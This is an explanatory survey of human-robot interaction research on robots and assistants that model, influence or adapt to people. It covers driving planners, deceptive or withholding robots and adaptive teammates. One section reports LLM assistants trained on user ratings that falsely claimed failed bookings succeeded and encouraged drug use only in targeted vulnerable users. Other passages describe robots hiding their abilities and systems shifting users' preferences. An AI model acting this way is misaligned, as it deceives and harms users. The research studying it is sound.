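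A robot can sometimes help a person by hiding something. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) describes a person building a tower of blocks with a robot that may or may not be able to reach the large blocks. Although the two have the same reward and the person is modelled as fully rational, the best plan is sometimes for a capable robot to behave exactly like a limited one. The robot needs time to reveal its ability and the person needs time to understand, so a short task may end before this helps. In online and in-person studies with 43 people, participants earned more in short interactions with robots that withheld information, and rated them about as highly as transparent ones.

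| Case | Same goal? | What the person comes to believe | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plates | partly | the robot finds carrying hard (false) | payoff falls from 4 to 2 |
| Pushing a table | partly | the robot cares little about the goal (exaggerated) | lower cost |
| Protective gear | yes | the building is safe, or the robot is unreliable | safer, if the model is right |
| Maze | yes | the robot is heading for a certain target (true) | better target |
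| Block tower | yes | nothing new about the robot | higher reward in short tasks |

Harm is the hardest of the four features to settle, because it depends on what the result is compared with. Without a robot, the person in the plate game would carry all four plates and get 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 2. The robot that tricks them also leaves them with 2, so it does no harm compared with having no robot, but it halves their payoff compared with an honest robot. The honest robot seems the fairer comparison, since a person who is promised help can reasonably expect the robot to do its share.

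A system's influence may also change people's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if a system kept showing them to him. The first exposure gives a reward of −100 by Bob's original standards, and each later one gives 100 by his new standards. A system that adds up these rewards will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead. Shorter planning would prevent this manipulation, but it encourages others, such as clickbait that attracts users now and loses their trust later.

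The researchers compared eight objectives a system could pursue when preferences can change. Each one either allowed influence that people might object to or was so cautious that the system could do almost nothing. One of their own proposals requires that the person be no worse off than if the system had done nothing, judged by any set of preferences the person might have. It also rules out any policy if another would be better by at least one of those sets and worse by none. In the plate game, the robot's trick meets the first condition, because the person gets 2 either way, but fails the second, because an honest robot would give them 4. In Bob's case, the proposal allows the system only to do nothing.

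Consent can avoid some of these difficulties. A rehabilitation patient can agree beforehand that the robot will sometimes withhold help, even if they don't know when. That agreement would cover withholding help to make the patient exercise, but not to save the robot's battery.

### Assistants trained to please their users

The same incentive can arise without a planner or an explicit model of the person. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to get positive ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the tool, and they tended to give poor ratings if the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

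In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Only 2 per cent of them would reward the assistant for encouraging the habit. The trained model learned to recognise these users from details about their character and encouraged the habit only in them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

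Williams and colleagues then used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and became more likely to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the users were language models with instructions on how to react. Real users may be harder to fool. They may also complain when they arrive at the airport without a ticket, but a rating collected at the end of the chat would miss that complaint.

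## What happens when people learn to anticipate the robot?

A robot can steer a person's behavior only while it predicts their reactions correctly. The 2016 driving planner predicts the same reaction to a merge on the fiftieth drive as on the first, even if the human driver has noticed by then that the robot car brakes to avoid a crash.

### Drivers who stopped yielding

In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), Sagheb, Mun and colleagues tested how long a car's influence on a human driver lasts. Their simulated car planned its actions using a model of a driver who always chose the best response to them, and it earned more reward the more slowly the human drove. A collision carried a penalty of 10 for the car and 100 for the modelled driver, so the car could plan on the driver giving way rather than risking a crash.

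Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another ten people drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practised on empty roads until they reached expert scores, so that improving driving skills would not explain any later change.

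People yielded to the car at first but learned to ignore it or drive around it. If it always merged into the left lane, for example, a driver could pass on the right. Online participants passed the car significantly more often in their last encounter than in their first. The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout, where they rarely yielded even at first. Perhaps they thought they had right of way there.

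The in-person drivers got significantly further along the road on their last drive than on their first in all three settings. The average gain was about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the gains, a large effect, but the 30 comparisons came from only ten people. The study had no control condition in which the car left drivers alone, so some of the change may be because drivers would have grown bolder around any simulated car.

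### Planning for a reaction that changes

In their 2025 framework, Sagheb and colleagues make the person's changing reaction part of what the robot has to infer. The robot's model of the person has three parts:

u_H = π(x, z)

z′ = g_s(x, u_R, u_H, z, φ)

φ′ = g_l(x, u_R, u_H, φ)

Here x is the physical situation, u_H is the person's action, and u_R is the robot's. z is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and φ is the rule by which they change strategy, such as "slow down if the car merges". In the third line, that rule can change too, so a driver who has yielded ten times may start to speed up when the car merges.

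The robot can see x but not z or φ. This makes the problem a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP), a POMDP in which the agent sees part of the state directly. A planner that solves it can weigh the immediate benefit of a merge against its effect on the driver's later behaviour.

Earlier planners are simplified versions of this one. If z is just the robot's plan and there is no φ, the result is the best-responding driver. If φ exists but never changes, the robot can follow a person's shifts in strategy but assumes the person will always shift in the same way. NestRL makes a similar assumption, because its training partners adapt to the robot under a fixed policy.

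One simulation shows why the third line matters. The simulated driver normally reacts to the car. If the car has merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver starts to expect the car to react instead. A crash makes the driver defensive again. A car that merges every time therefore loses its influence after the fourth merge, while one that merges only three times in every six can keep it. Over 100 encounters, the new planner slowed these drivers more than the best-response planner did, with fewer collisions. The new planner had an advantage because its model already included both kinds of driver, so it only had to infer which one it faced.

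Sagheb and colleagues then compared three versions of the car with 20 people in a driving simulator. One used the new planner, another used the best-response planner, and the third used the best-response planner with random noise added to its movements. Each person met each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for a total of 180 drives per person.

All three cars influenced people at the start, but only the one with the new planner still did at the end. Drivers made significantly less progress with that car than with either alternative, in both settings. It also had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, and about as many as the car with added noise on the highway.

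The table shows effect sizes calculated from the F values of the statistical tests. The measure is partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation between comparable drives that the choice of planner accounts for.

| Measure | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's progress | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Car's reward | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Collisions | 0.01 | 0.11 |

By convention, 0.01 is small and 0.14 is large. The tests treated the 600 drives with each car in each setting as independent, but the same 20 people did all of them, so the differences are less certain than the tests suggest.

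Participants found the car with the new planner harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more. They scored points for making progress, while the car earned reward for slowing them down, so their goals conflicted except in avoiding collisions. Sagheb and colleagues present the car's aim as keeping people to a safe speed, but the same planner could help a car designed only to get home first.

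### Keeping people guessing

The full planner takes a lot of computation, so Sagheb and colleagues also tested a shortcut, which gives the robot extra reward for being hard to read:

total reward = task reward + λ × H(b)

Here b is the person's belief about the robot's aims, for instance how likely they think the robot is to give way to avoid a collision. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit if the person thinks both possibilities are equally likely, and about 0.47 bits if they are 90 per cent sure of one. With λ = 2, a robot would give up to 2 × (1 − 0.47) = 1.06 of its task reward to keep the person at 50 per cent rather than 90 per cent sure.

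In the 2022 simulations, a car with this bonus slowed five kinds of simulated driver more than a best-response planner did, with or without added noise. One of the five imitated how the first study's in-person participants drove in their first four highway drives, and another imitated how they drove in their last four.

The researchers then tested the method with a drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room, collecting blocks to build a tower, while the drone flew across their path. One version of the drone always backed off when a person came within a fixed distance. The other varied the distance, sometimes giving way early and sometimes only at the last moment. Each participant crossed paths with each version 25 times.

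The predictable drone spent significantly more time backing away than the unpredictable one, by about 0.7 standard deviations. People seemed to push ahead of it more as they got used to it, but the increase from the first eight crossings to the last eight was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The study is therefore better evidence that people yield to an unpredictable drone than that they learn to exploit a predictable one. Time spent backing away depends partly on the drone's own rule, so it does not measure only people's choices.

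This method does the opposite of what designers of legible robots intend. People make room because they can't tell whether the drone will stop, and that may be a poor way to treat someone who has to share a warehouse with it every day.

### Drivers who exploit a cautious car

A car that always gives way has no influence to lose, but people can learn to take advantage of it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues studied this in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), using an online game in which a person and a simulated self-driving car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that starts closer has right of way. Participants played 20 rounds, earning 13 cents a round minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

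For 18 participants, the car always followed the right-of-way rules and backed off the bridge if the person drove onto it. For another 37, it was equally cautious until the person bullied it, either by forcing it back when it had right of way or by blocking it until time ran out. It then punished them in the next round and returned to normal if they did not bully it again.

The researchers wanted a punishment that was safe and no harsher than necessary. They therefore computed the policy that maximises the car's own payoff while keeping the person's below a cap:

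best punishment = the policy that maximises V_car, given that V_person ≤ θ

The calculation assumes that the person best-responds to the car's policy. In the simplified game the researchers solved, a person who crosses first earns 12 cents, and one who waits for the car to cross at full speed earns 10. Without a cap, the car's best policy is to cross first every time, so a car that planned only for its own payoff would also bully. With θ set at 2 cents, the car drives onto the bridge and blocks it for 18 seconds before finishing. A person who bullies therefore gains about 2 cents in one round and loses at least 8 in the next.

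| | Always cautious car | Punishing car |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 37 |
| Bullied the car at least once | 16 | 31 |
| Bullied it again | 16 | 17 |
| Called their own driving fair | 32% | 73% |
| Called the car's driving fair | 91% | 85% |

The difference in repeat bullying is statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Most people in the first group knew they were being unfair but carried on. One described the car as "completely submissive". Their behavior is consistent with the one-off games in which people felt little guilt about exploiting AI partners. The second group rated the car nearly as fair as the first group did, even though it sometimes delayed them on purpose.

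The punishing car also honked while someone was bullying it and throughout the next round, so the experiment can't separate the horn's effect from the delay's. In their comments, participants mostly mentioned the delay. The stakes were only a few cents. In real traffic, the delay would also hold up everyone behind the bully. The method also relies on the car meeting the same driver again and recognising them, but on a public road the driver will probably meet a different self-driving car next time.

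### When it pays to be predictable

Cooper and colleagues noticed that without the horn, people did not understand why the car was blocking them. A threat can only deter people who can work out what triggers it. Karabag, Smith and colleagues study this problem more generally in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023). In their games, a leader such as a self-driving car commits to a strategy, and a follower has to infer it from the leader's past actions.

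In the main example, a car approaches a pedestrian who is about to cross illegally. The car's software makes it stop with a fixed probability p, and the car and the pedestrian choose at the same moment.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops | car 0, pedestrian 2 | car 0, pedestrian 1 |
| Car drives on | car 2, pedestrian 0 | car −8, pedestrian 1 |

Stepping out is worth 1 to the pedestrian whatever the car does. Waiting is worth 2p on average, where p is the probability that the car stops, so the pedestrian waits if p is above 0.5. If the pedestrian knows p, the car does best by stopping just over half the time. The pedestrian then waits, and the car gets about 1 on average.

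But pedestrians can't read the car's software. Suppose they judge it by how often it has stopped so far. If they have seen the car once and it drove on, they conclude that it never stops, and step out. The car's expected reward is then −8(1 − p). If they saw it stop, they wait, and its expected reward is 2(1 − p). The next table gives the averages after one encounter and after nine.

| How often the car stops | Pedestrian knows p | Has seen the car once | Has seen it nine times |
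|---|---|---|---|
| just over 50% | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 60% | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.27 |
| 75% | 0.5 | −0.13 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| always | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strategy that is best in theory performs worst in practice here, because a little bad luck is enough to make the pedestrian misjudge the car. After one encounter, stopping 90 per cent of the time works best, and stopping less often becomes worthwhile only as the pedestrian gathers evidence.

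Karabag and colleagues call the reward lost in this way the inferability gap, and prove a limit on how large it can be. If the follower best-responds to what they have seen, and payoffs are rescaled to span a range of 1, the gap at the kth encounter is at most

ν / (d × √(k − 1))

where ν measures how random the leader's strategy is and d is its distance from the point at which the follower would change their mind. A leader that always does the same thing has ν = 0, so the gap disappears after one encounter. For any other strategy, halving this limit takes about four times as many encounters. In one simulation with a nearly rational pedestrian, the strategy that was best in theory was still behind more predictable ones after 100 encounters.

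A car can be hard to predict even if it does not choose at random. It may decide whether to stop based on its exact distance from the pedestrian, but someone who cannot judge that distance may see a car that sometimes stops and sometimes does not.

Karabag and colleagues tested the idea with 24 people in a driving simulator. Participants drove up to a T-junction and met an automated car on the through road, with the same payoffs as in the pedestrian example. The six kinds of car stopped between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. Each participant met two kinds, 15 times each, and estimated before every encounter how likely the car was to stop.

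Most people began by estimating that the car would stop about 50 per cent of the time. Their estimates quickly approached the truth for cars that nearly always or hardly ever stopped, but varied more for the others. The car that stopped 60 per cent of the time should have earned the most if people had known its strategy. Instead, it earned less than the cars that stopped 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Its average reward was negative, so it would have done better by always stopping.

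People tended to stop for cars that usually drove on, even when they would have scored more by going, so those cars did better than the theory predicted. The comparison is rough, with about eight people for each kind of car, but it agrees with the calculation.

How far the two sides' interests overlap largely explains why this finding seems to conflict with the drone study, in which being unpredictable helped the robot. If one side's gain is the other's loss, a person who misjudges the robot hurts only themselves, so the robot has little reason to be clear. The car rewarded for slowing drivers down was close to this case. If both sides want nearly the same thing, the robot can pick one action and stick to it, which leaves nothing to misjudge. Karabag and colleagues prove that a good strategy with a limited gap exists in both cases. Being misunderstood is most damaging when interests overlap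 only partly, as they do at the crossing and probably on most roads.

### Leading only the people who will follow

People also differ in how willing they are to change their approach to a task. A robot that always keeps to its own approach may annoy someone who won't change theirs, and one that always follows the person may miss a better way of doing the task. In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues designed a robot that learns how willing the person it is working with is to change.

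In one task, a person and a robot have to turn a table before carrying it out of a room. They can turn it so that either the robot or the person faces the door. It is better for the robot to face the door because its sensors can then see the way out, but the person doesn't know this. If the two push in opposite directions, the table does not move.

The bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that people remember only the last few steps. At each step, they compare the direction they have been pushing in with the robot's, and switch to the robot's with probability α, their adaptability. Otherwise they keep their own. The model doesn't represent people's beliefs about why the robot pushes the way it does, so it avoids nested reasoning while still allowing people to adapt.

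The robot treats α as hidden and considers five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose all five seem equally likely at first, so the average is 0.5. If the person sees that the robot disagrees but keeps pushing their own way, the robot multiplies each value's probability by 1 − α. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average falls to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to about 0.17.

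Suppose turning the table the better way is worth 5 more than turning it the other way, and each further attempt to persuade the person carries a penalty of 1. Trying once more is then worthwhile if the probability that the person will switch is above 0.2. The robot would persist after the first refusal and give in after the second. The actual planner looks further ahead but makes the same kind of trade-off.

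Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the robot online with 69 people, who pressed buttons to turn a simulated table. They had chosen a starting position that made the worse direction look shorter, and included only people who preferred it. The participants worked with one of three robots:

- The fixed robot always pushed towards the better position.
- The adaptive robot used the model to decide whether to persist or give in.
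- The cross-trained robot swapped roles with the person to learn their preference, then followed it.

With the adaptive robot, 57 per cent of people switched to the better position, compared with 26 per cent for the cross-trained robot (p = 0.036). Everyone switched with the fixed robot, because there was no other way to finish. But people trusted the fixed robot significantly less than the adaptive one (p = 0.048). They were not significantly more satisfied with the adaptive robot, possibly because the task was short.

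The adaptive robot led more people to the better position without a noticeable loss of trust. People rated it no worse than the cross-trained robot on trustworthiness, intelligence and teamwork, allowing a margin of half a point on a five-point scale.

The participants' comments help explain the result. Some who gave way invented reasons for the robot's behaviour, such as that it might not be able to move backwards. Among those who would not give way, some called the fixed robot stubborn, while others said the adaptive robot had understood which way they wanted to go.

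In a pilot with 30 people, the robot assumed that they remembered only the previous step. In 23 per cent of cases, the person and the robot kept swapping directions, like pedestrians dodging the same way on a narrow pavement. When the person returned to their original direction, the robot took this for agreement with its own previous move and wrongly concluded that they were adaptable. Assuming a memory of three steps solved the problem in this task.

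Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) report two further experiments in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, a longer account of the work. They expected stubborn people to come to trust a robot that gave in to them, and then to become more willing to follow it. A study of repeated table-carrying with 43 people did not support this.

The other experiment, with 58 people, added a task in which the person and the robot had to avoid each other in a hallway. People who had not adapted in the table task were also less likely to adapt in the hallway. Willingness to adapt may therefore carry over between tasks better than depth of reasoning, which varied a lot between families of games. If so, a robot could use what it learned about someone in one task when it works with them on another.

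The model does not explain why a person switches, but they may do so because they have learned what the robot can do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models people whose expectations of a robot's abilities change as they work with it. The robot can then choose between an action that reveals an ability and one that works best given what the person already knows. In an experiment with people, this approach improved team performance significantly compared with assuming that people would adapt completely.

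### Users who steer their recommendations

People also learn to anticipate software that chooses what they see. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* that users change their behaviour to shape what a recommender system will show them later. But these systems typically treat a click as a response to the item on the screen. Researchers had long made the same assumption, according to CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*.

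A user might skip a cooking video they would enjoy because watching it would fill their feed with recipes. A system that takes the skip literally is at level 1, like a literal robot, and the user who plans around that system is at level 2, like a pedagogic human. Unlike a pedagogic human, though, the user may not want to teach the system their tastes.

Users can also do this together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) analyses large grassroots movements on social media whose members encourage one another to interact with content in ways that change what the platform recommends. In a model that treats each person as acting alone, such a campaign would look like a sudden change in many people's tastes.

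Adding a level to the system's model of its users would not necessarily help them. A level-3 system could correctly infer that the person who skipped the cooking video likes cooking, then recommend more recipes and give them the feed they were trying to avoid. The skip was evidence of what they wanted to see next, so the literal system would serve them better in this case.

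## Do deeper or adjustable models help in experiments with people?

A user who hides a taste for cooking videos is better off if the system does not realize they are hiding it. A teacher, by contrast, benefits from a pupil that knows what the teacher thinks it has learned, because the pupil can correct the teacher when that belief is wrong. Callaghan and colleagues used their card-sorting task to test whether people teach such a pupil better.

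### A learner that tracks what its teacher thinks it knows

Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, with three possible values for each. The rule uses one of these features. Cards with one value go in the first bin, cards with another go in the second, and cards with the third can go in either. That makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible rules.

Suppose the rule sends red to the first bin and blue to the second. Teachers are inclined to place red and blue cards because these look most typical of the rule, but no number of them can identify it. The same placements would also fit a rule that sends red to the first bin and green to the second, or one that sends green to the first and blue to the second. To rule out both alternatives, the teacher has to put a green card in each bin.

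The learner's models of its teacher allow for this habit, known as the representativeness heuristic, and for confirmation bias, which leads teachers to expect the learner to talk about the feature they are teaching. The learner gives more weight to the models that best predict the teacher's cards. It comments on what the teacher seems to be teaching only when the teacher's idea of what the learner knows seems far enough from the truth.

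Callaghan and colleagues compared level 2 only with level 0, because levels 0 and 1 are equivalent in this task. A level-1 learner would differ from a level-0 one only in modelling what the teacher believes the rule to be, and the teacher always knows the rule. A level-2 learner also models what the teacher believes about the learner, which can be wrong.

The researchers recruited 35 people and analysed the results of 30. Each taught three virtual learners on a screen: the level-2 learner and two level-0 learners that could only express uncertainty about the rule. Participants could earn an extra dollar by ending the lesson as soon as the learner knew the rule. To let the level-0 learners say as much as the level-2 learner, the researchers allowed them two statements instead of one at some steps. One made two statements whenever the level-2 model would have, and the other did so at random.

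The main measure was how much information a teacher's next card gave, as a share of what the best available card offered. After one statement, which had the same form for all three learners, teachers chose more informative cards with the two learners that used the level-2 model's timing than with the random one. After two statements, they chose more informative cards with the level-2 learner than with either of the others (p < 0.003 for both). So both the timing and the wording seem to have helped.

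The lessons themselves were not clearly more efficient. With the level-2 learner, teachers made fewer premature attempts to end the lesson and placed fewer cards before ending it successfully, but both overall differences were only marginally significant (p < 0.10 and p < 0.082). The researchers found no difference in how long teachers took or how many unnecessary cards they placed after the learner knew the rule.

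| Average rating | Level 0, level-2 timing | Level 0, random timing | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of feedback | 3.14 | 3.14 | 3.62 |
| Relevance of feedback | 3.03 | 2.90 | 3.17 |
| Confidence in knowing what the learner understood | 2.45 | 2.66 | 2.90 |
| Confidence that the learner knew the rule at the end | 3.18 | 3.02 | 3.23 |

Only the difference in usefulness was significant. Many participants said the learners were equally easy to teach or impossible to tell apart, so they apparently taught the level-2 learner better without noticing.

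The baselines make this study careful but hard to generalise from. The better level-0 learner took its timing from the level-2 model, so it was not an ordinary level-0 learner. The level-2 learner's extra sentence both acknowledged what the teacher was trying to convey and pointed out a rival possibility. A simpler learner could name two surviving possibilities together without modelling the teacher, but the study did not test such a learner.

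### An assistant that speaks when it would change a plan

The household assistant in *GOMA* deals with mistaken beliefs about where things are. *GOMA* numbers its two levels of reasoning 0 and 1. On the scale used here, the assistant is at level 1 because it tracks what the user believes about the rooms but not what the user believes about the assistant.

The assistant decides whether to share a fact by predicting the user's plan with and without it:

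value of telling = Σ P_after(a) × ln[P_after(a) / P_before(a)] − C

P_before and P_after are the probabilities that the user will take action a next, before and after hearing the fact, and C is the penalty for speaking. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Suppose C is 0.5 and a user who needs a plate is opening cupboards, with a 0.1 probability of going to the coffee table next. If the assistant tells them the plate is on the coffee table, they will certainly go there, so telling them is worth ln(1/0.1) − 0.5, or about 1.8. If the probability were already 0.9, the value would be about −0.4 and the assistant would keep quiet. It decides whether to ask a question in the same way, based on how much the answer would change its own plan.

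The formula rewards a change of plan whether or not the new plan is much better. This shortcut worked well in simulation. In a two-room version of Overcooked where finished food cools, the team's total penalty for steps, messages and cold food was 58.1 with this formula, 65.1 when the assistant never spoke, and 72.0 when it gave an update after every subtask and regularly asked for one. In a household simulator, working alone took about 1.56 times as many steps as working with the assistant.

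Twelve people then did household tasks in the simulator, once alone and once with each of four assistants, for 60 trials in total. They finished fastest with GOMA's assistant and rated it best on all four questions. Another assistant mentioned objects the user didn't know about, whether or not they were relevant. This had helped slightly in simulation, but real people stopped paying attention to it and did no better than with a silent assistant. A third, based on a language model, inferred the user's goal the same way GOMA's assistant did but reported only its own progress. Participants thought only GOMA's assistant understood what they wanted.

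The assistant that mentioned irrelevant objects also took account of what the user did not know, but it could not tell which facts mattered. The study is therefore better evidence for inferring people's goals and speaking sparingly than for tracking their beliefs. It did not test an assistant that inferred the goal and simply announced where every useful object was.

### A robot that notices that someone has swapped the toys

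Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, tried to separate the value of modelling a person's beliefs from that of modelling their wishes. In their online task, a person asks a virtual robot to tidy away a ball and a teddy bear, and points to the location of the one it should pick up first. Fog then hides the room and the toys change places, so the person has a false belief about where each toy is. The scenario adapts the Sally–Anne test, in which a child has to predict where a character will look for a ball that was moved while she was away.

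The robot's model infers the person's beliefs and preferences together, by the Bayesian reasoning described earlier. Learning to plan each part of the job separately, fetching and then delivering, keeps the computation manageable. The 110 participants each met one of four robots:

| What the robot considers | What it does |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and wishes | goes to the chosen place, reports the swap and asks which toy to take |
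| Beliefs only | reports the swap and carries on |
| Wishes only | goes to the chosen place and announces that it is taking the suggested object |
| Neither | goes to the other place and announces that it is taking the object |

Participants rated the two robots that reported the swap as more transparent than the two that did not. The transparency score combined answers to three questions about whether participants understood the robot, could predict it and found that it behaved as expected. But the robot that considered both beliefs and wishes did not score significantly higher than the beliefs-only robot on transparency or on how well it seemed to understand people's minds. Trust differed significantly only between the beliefs-only robot and the one that considered neither, although Angelopoulos and colleagues had expected people to trust the robot that considered both the most.

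With about 27 people per robot, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from also modelling wishes. The statistics also contain an error, because three comparisons of transparency have the same test value and sample size but different p values.

A bigger problem is that each robot spoke a fixed script. A robot that says the toys have changed places will naturally get higher ratings for explaining changes in the room, and a simple camera check could have produced that sentence. The researchers tested the Bayesian model separately on example scenarios, where its inferences were sensible. The ratings show that people like to hear about a swap, but not that the robot needs theory of mind to tell them. The study did not measure whether people worked better with any of the robots.

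### Learning whether the person will accept help

Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, studied when a robot should intervene in a person's actions. Participants steered a virtual robot across an eight-by-eight grid of ice to a goal, avoiding holes and slippery squares. People identified slippery squares correctly 90 per cent of the time in clear areas but only 40 per cent in fog. The robot was right 75 per cent of the time everywhere, so it was more accurate than people only in fog.

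The robot could allow a move, block it or replace it with its own, and it could explain itself. In a first study with 29 people, all the intervening robots used the same fixed rule to decide when to act. People scored highest when the robot took control and lowest when it never helped. But most people liked a robot that blocked moves and explained why, and the one that took control without explanation was the least popular. Explanations made no significant difference to scores.

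The researchers then built a robot that learns how likely each person is to accept its interventions. Suppose it starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the person accepts three of its first four interventions. The estimate becomes (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or about 0.67. The actual robot keeps a set of such estimates and uses them to simulate how the person will respond to each possible intervention. Like the table-carrying robot that estimated people's adaptability, it learns how someone reacts without modelling what they think of the robot.

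In a second study, 25 people played two rounds with each of three robots. They scored significantly higher with the adaptive robot than with the fixed-rule robot. They also trusted the adaptive robot more, and 68 per cent liked it best. The third robot adapted to people to make them fail, and it succeeded, so adapting helps only when the robot has the right aim.

It is less clear how much the model of the person contributed, because the adaptive robot also searched many possible futures and could vary how it intervened, while the fixed rule looked only a short way ahead. Natarajan and colleagues did build a robot that could separate these effects, with the same kind of search but no model of compliance. They tested it only on simulated people, and it did worse than the full version, especially when the simulated people were bad at the game.

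### Actions that reveal a person's level

A robot can estimate a person's depth of reasoning in a similar way. In *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans' Latent States* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a planner has to merge an automated car into a lane that a human driver occupies. It treats the driver's level (up to level 2) and precision as hidden, and updates the probability of each combination after every move. As in the simulated junctions without signals, level-1 drivers are cautious and level-2 drivers push ahead.

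The car can edge towards the other lane to find out which kind of driver it has met, as Sadigh and colleagues' car did to learn about driving style. Suppose the car initially assigns equal probability to levels 1 and 2. Suppose also that both kinds of driver would hold their speed if the car stayed in its lane, but that if it edges over the line, a level-1 driver slows down with probability 0.8 and a level-2 driver with probability 0.2. If the driver slows down, the probability of level 1 rises to 0.8, and a second slowdown raises it to about 0.94.

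Here too, the car gets extra reward for such moves:

total reward = task reward + η × [H(b) − expected H(b′)]

H is entropy, b is the car's current belief about the driver, and b′ is its belief after seeing the reaction. In the example, edging over reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 whichever way the driver reacts, a gain of 0.28 bits. Staying in lane gains no information. The weight η shrinks as the car becomes more certain, so the car stops probing once it is certain enough.

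The bonus is necessary because the planner saves time by comparing fixed sequences of eight moves, each lasting half a second. A fixed sequence cannot change in response to new observations, so gathering information would have no value in the plan without the bonus. The search is "anytime", meaning it can stop at any moment and return the best sequence found so far. On a laptop it produced eight decisions a second. A separate limit caps the estimated risk of a collision over the whole sequence at 5 per cent.

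Tian and colleagues compared this planner with one that estimated the driver's level without probing, and with one designed for a driver who always gives way. In simulation, both planners that estimated the level avoided crashes and deadlocks more than 95 per cent of the time. The third planner did noticeably worse with level-2 drivers. Probing made little difference to safety, but it let the car merge sooner.

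Ten people then drove against each planner three times in a simulator. The two planners that estimated the driver's level again had a higher success rate than the one that did not. The probing planner lost some reward at the start of each drive but completed the merge more efficiently. The researchers attribute the higher success rate in simulation to both their model of the driver and the limit on risk, so the comparison does not show how much came from estimating the level.

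The planner classified about 60 per cent of the participants as level 1. Tian and colleagues note that this agrees with results from other games, but the figure depends on the reward that the car assumes drivers have. A driver who gives way out of courtesy would look like a cautious one who expects the other car to keep going. The distinction may not matter in a single merge, since both drivers will make room. It could matter the next time, because the cautious driver might stop yielding after learning that the car backs off.

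### Agents built on language models

Mu and colleagues' language-model agents failed whenever their levels did not complement each other, but one version adjusts its own level. It keeps three models of its partner, at levels 0, 1 and 2. Before each move, it predicts what the partner would do under each model, and afterwards it counts which predictions were wrong. One variant uses the model with the fewest mistakes. Another multiplies a model's weight by exp(−1), or about 0.37, for each mistake, and picks a model at random in proportion to the weights.

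Suppose two agents are playing the game where they have to choose different options. Both have chosen A, and the real partner then stays with A twice. The level-0 and level-2 models of the partner wrongly predicted a switch both times, so the agent now gives the level-1 model 79 per cent of the weight. The agent cannot tell levels 0 and 2 apart in this game, but it does not need to, because it should reply to both in the same way.

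Mu and colleagues report that the adaptive agent coordinated reliably with different types of partner. The method guarantees that, in the long run, the agent will not make many more wrong predictions than the best of its three imaginary partners. This guarantee is of little help if none of the three resembles the person, or if the encounter lasts only a few moves. These experiments also paired artificial agents with each other, so they do not show whether a person working with the agent would notice its changes of level or try to adjust at the same time.

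*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 68 participants made burgers in an online kitchen with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. The person and the agent could see each other's actions. Everyone worked with two versions of the agent, only one of which used the person's past actions and messages to form beliefs about them and adjusted its behaviour accordingly. Messages could go both ways between person and agent in some groups, one way in others, and not at all in the rest.

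The agent's theory of mind made no significant difference to the team's performance, but it helped people understand the agent and made them feel that the agent understood them. This feeling came mainly from the agent's actions and less from its messages. Teams that could send messages both ways performed worse than the others, and most participants found that messages added to their workload.

The result seems to conflict with the finding that people worked faster with *GOMA*'s assistant, which also talked to them, but the tasks were different. In the household simulator, each partner knew the locations of things the other could not see, so one sentence could save a long search. In the burger kitchen, both could see most of what they needed, and reading a message took time away from cooking. An assistant may therefore benefit more from tracking a person's beliefs when those beliefs are likely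 to differ from its own.

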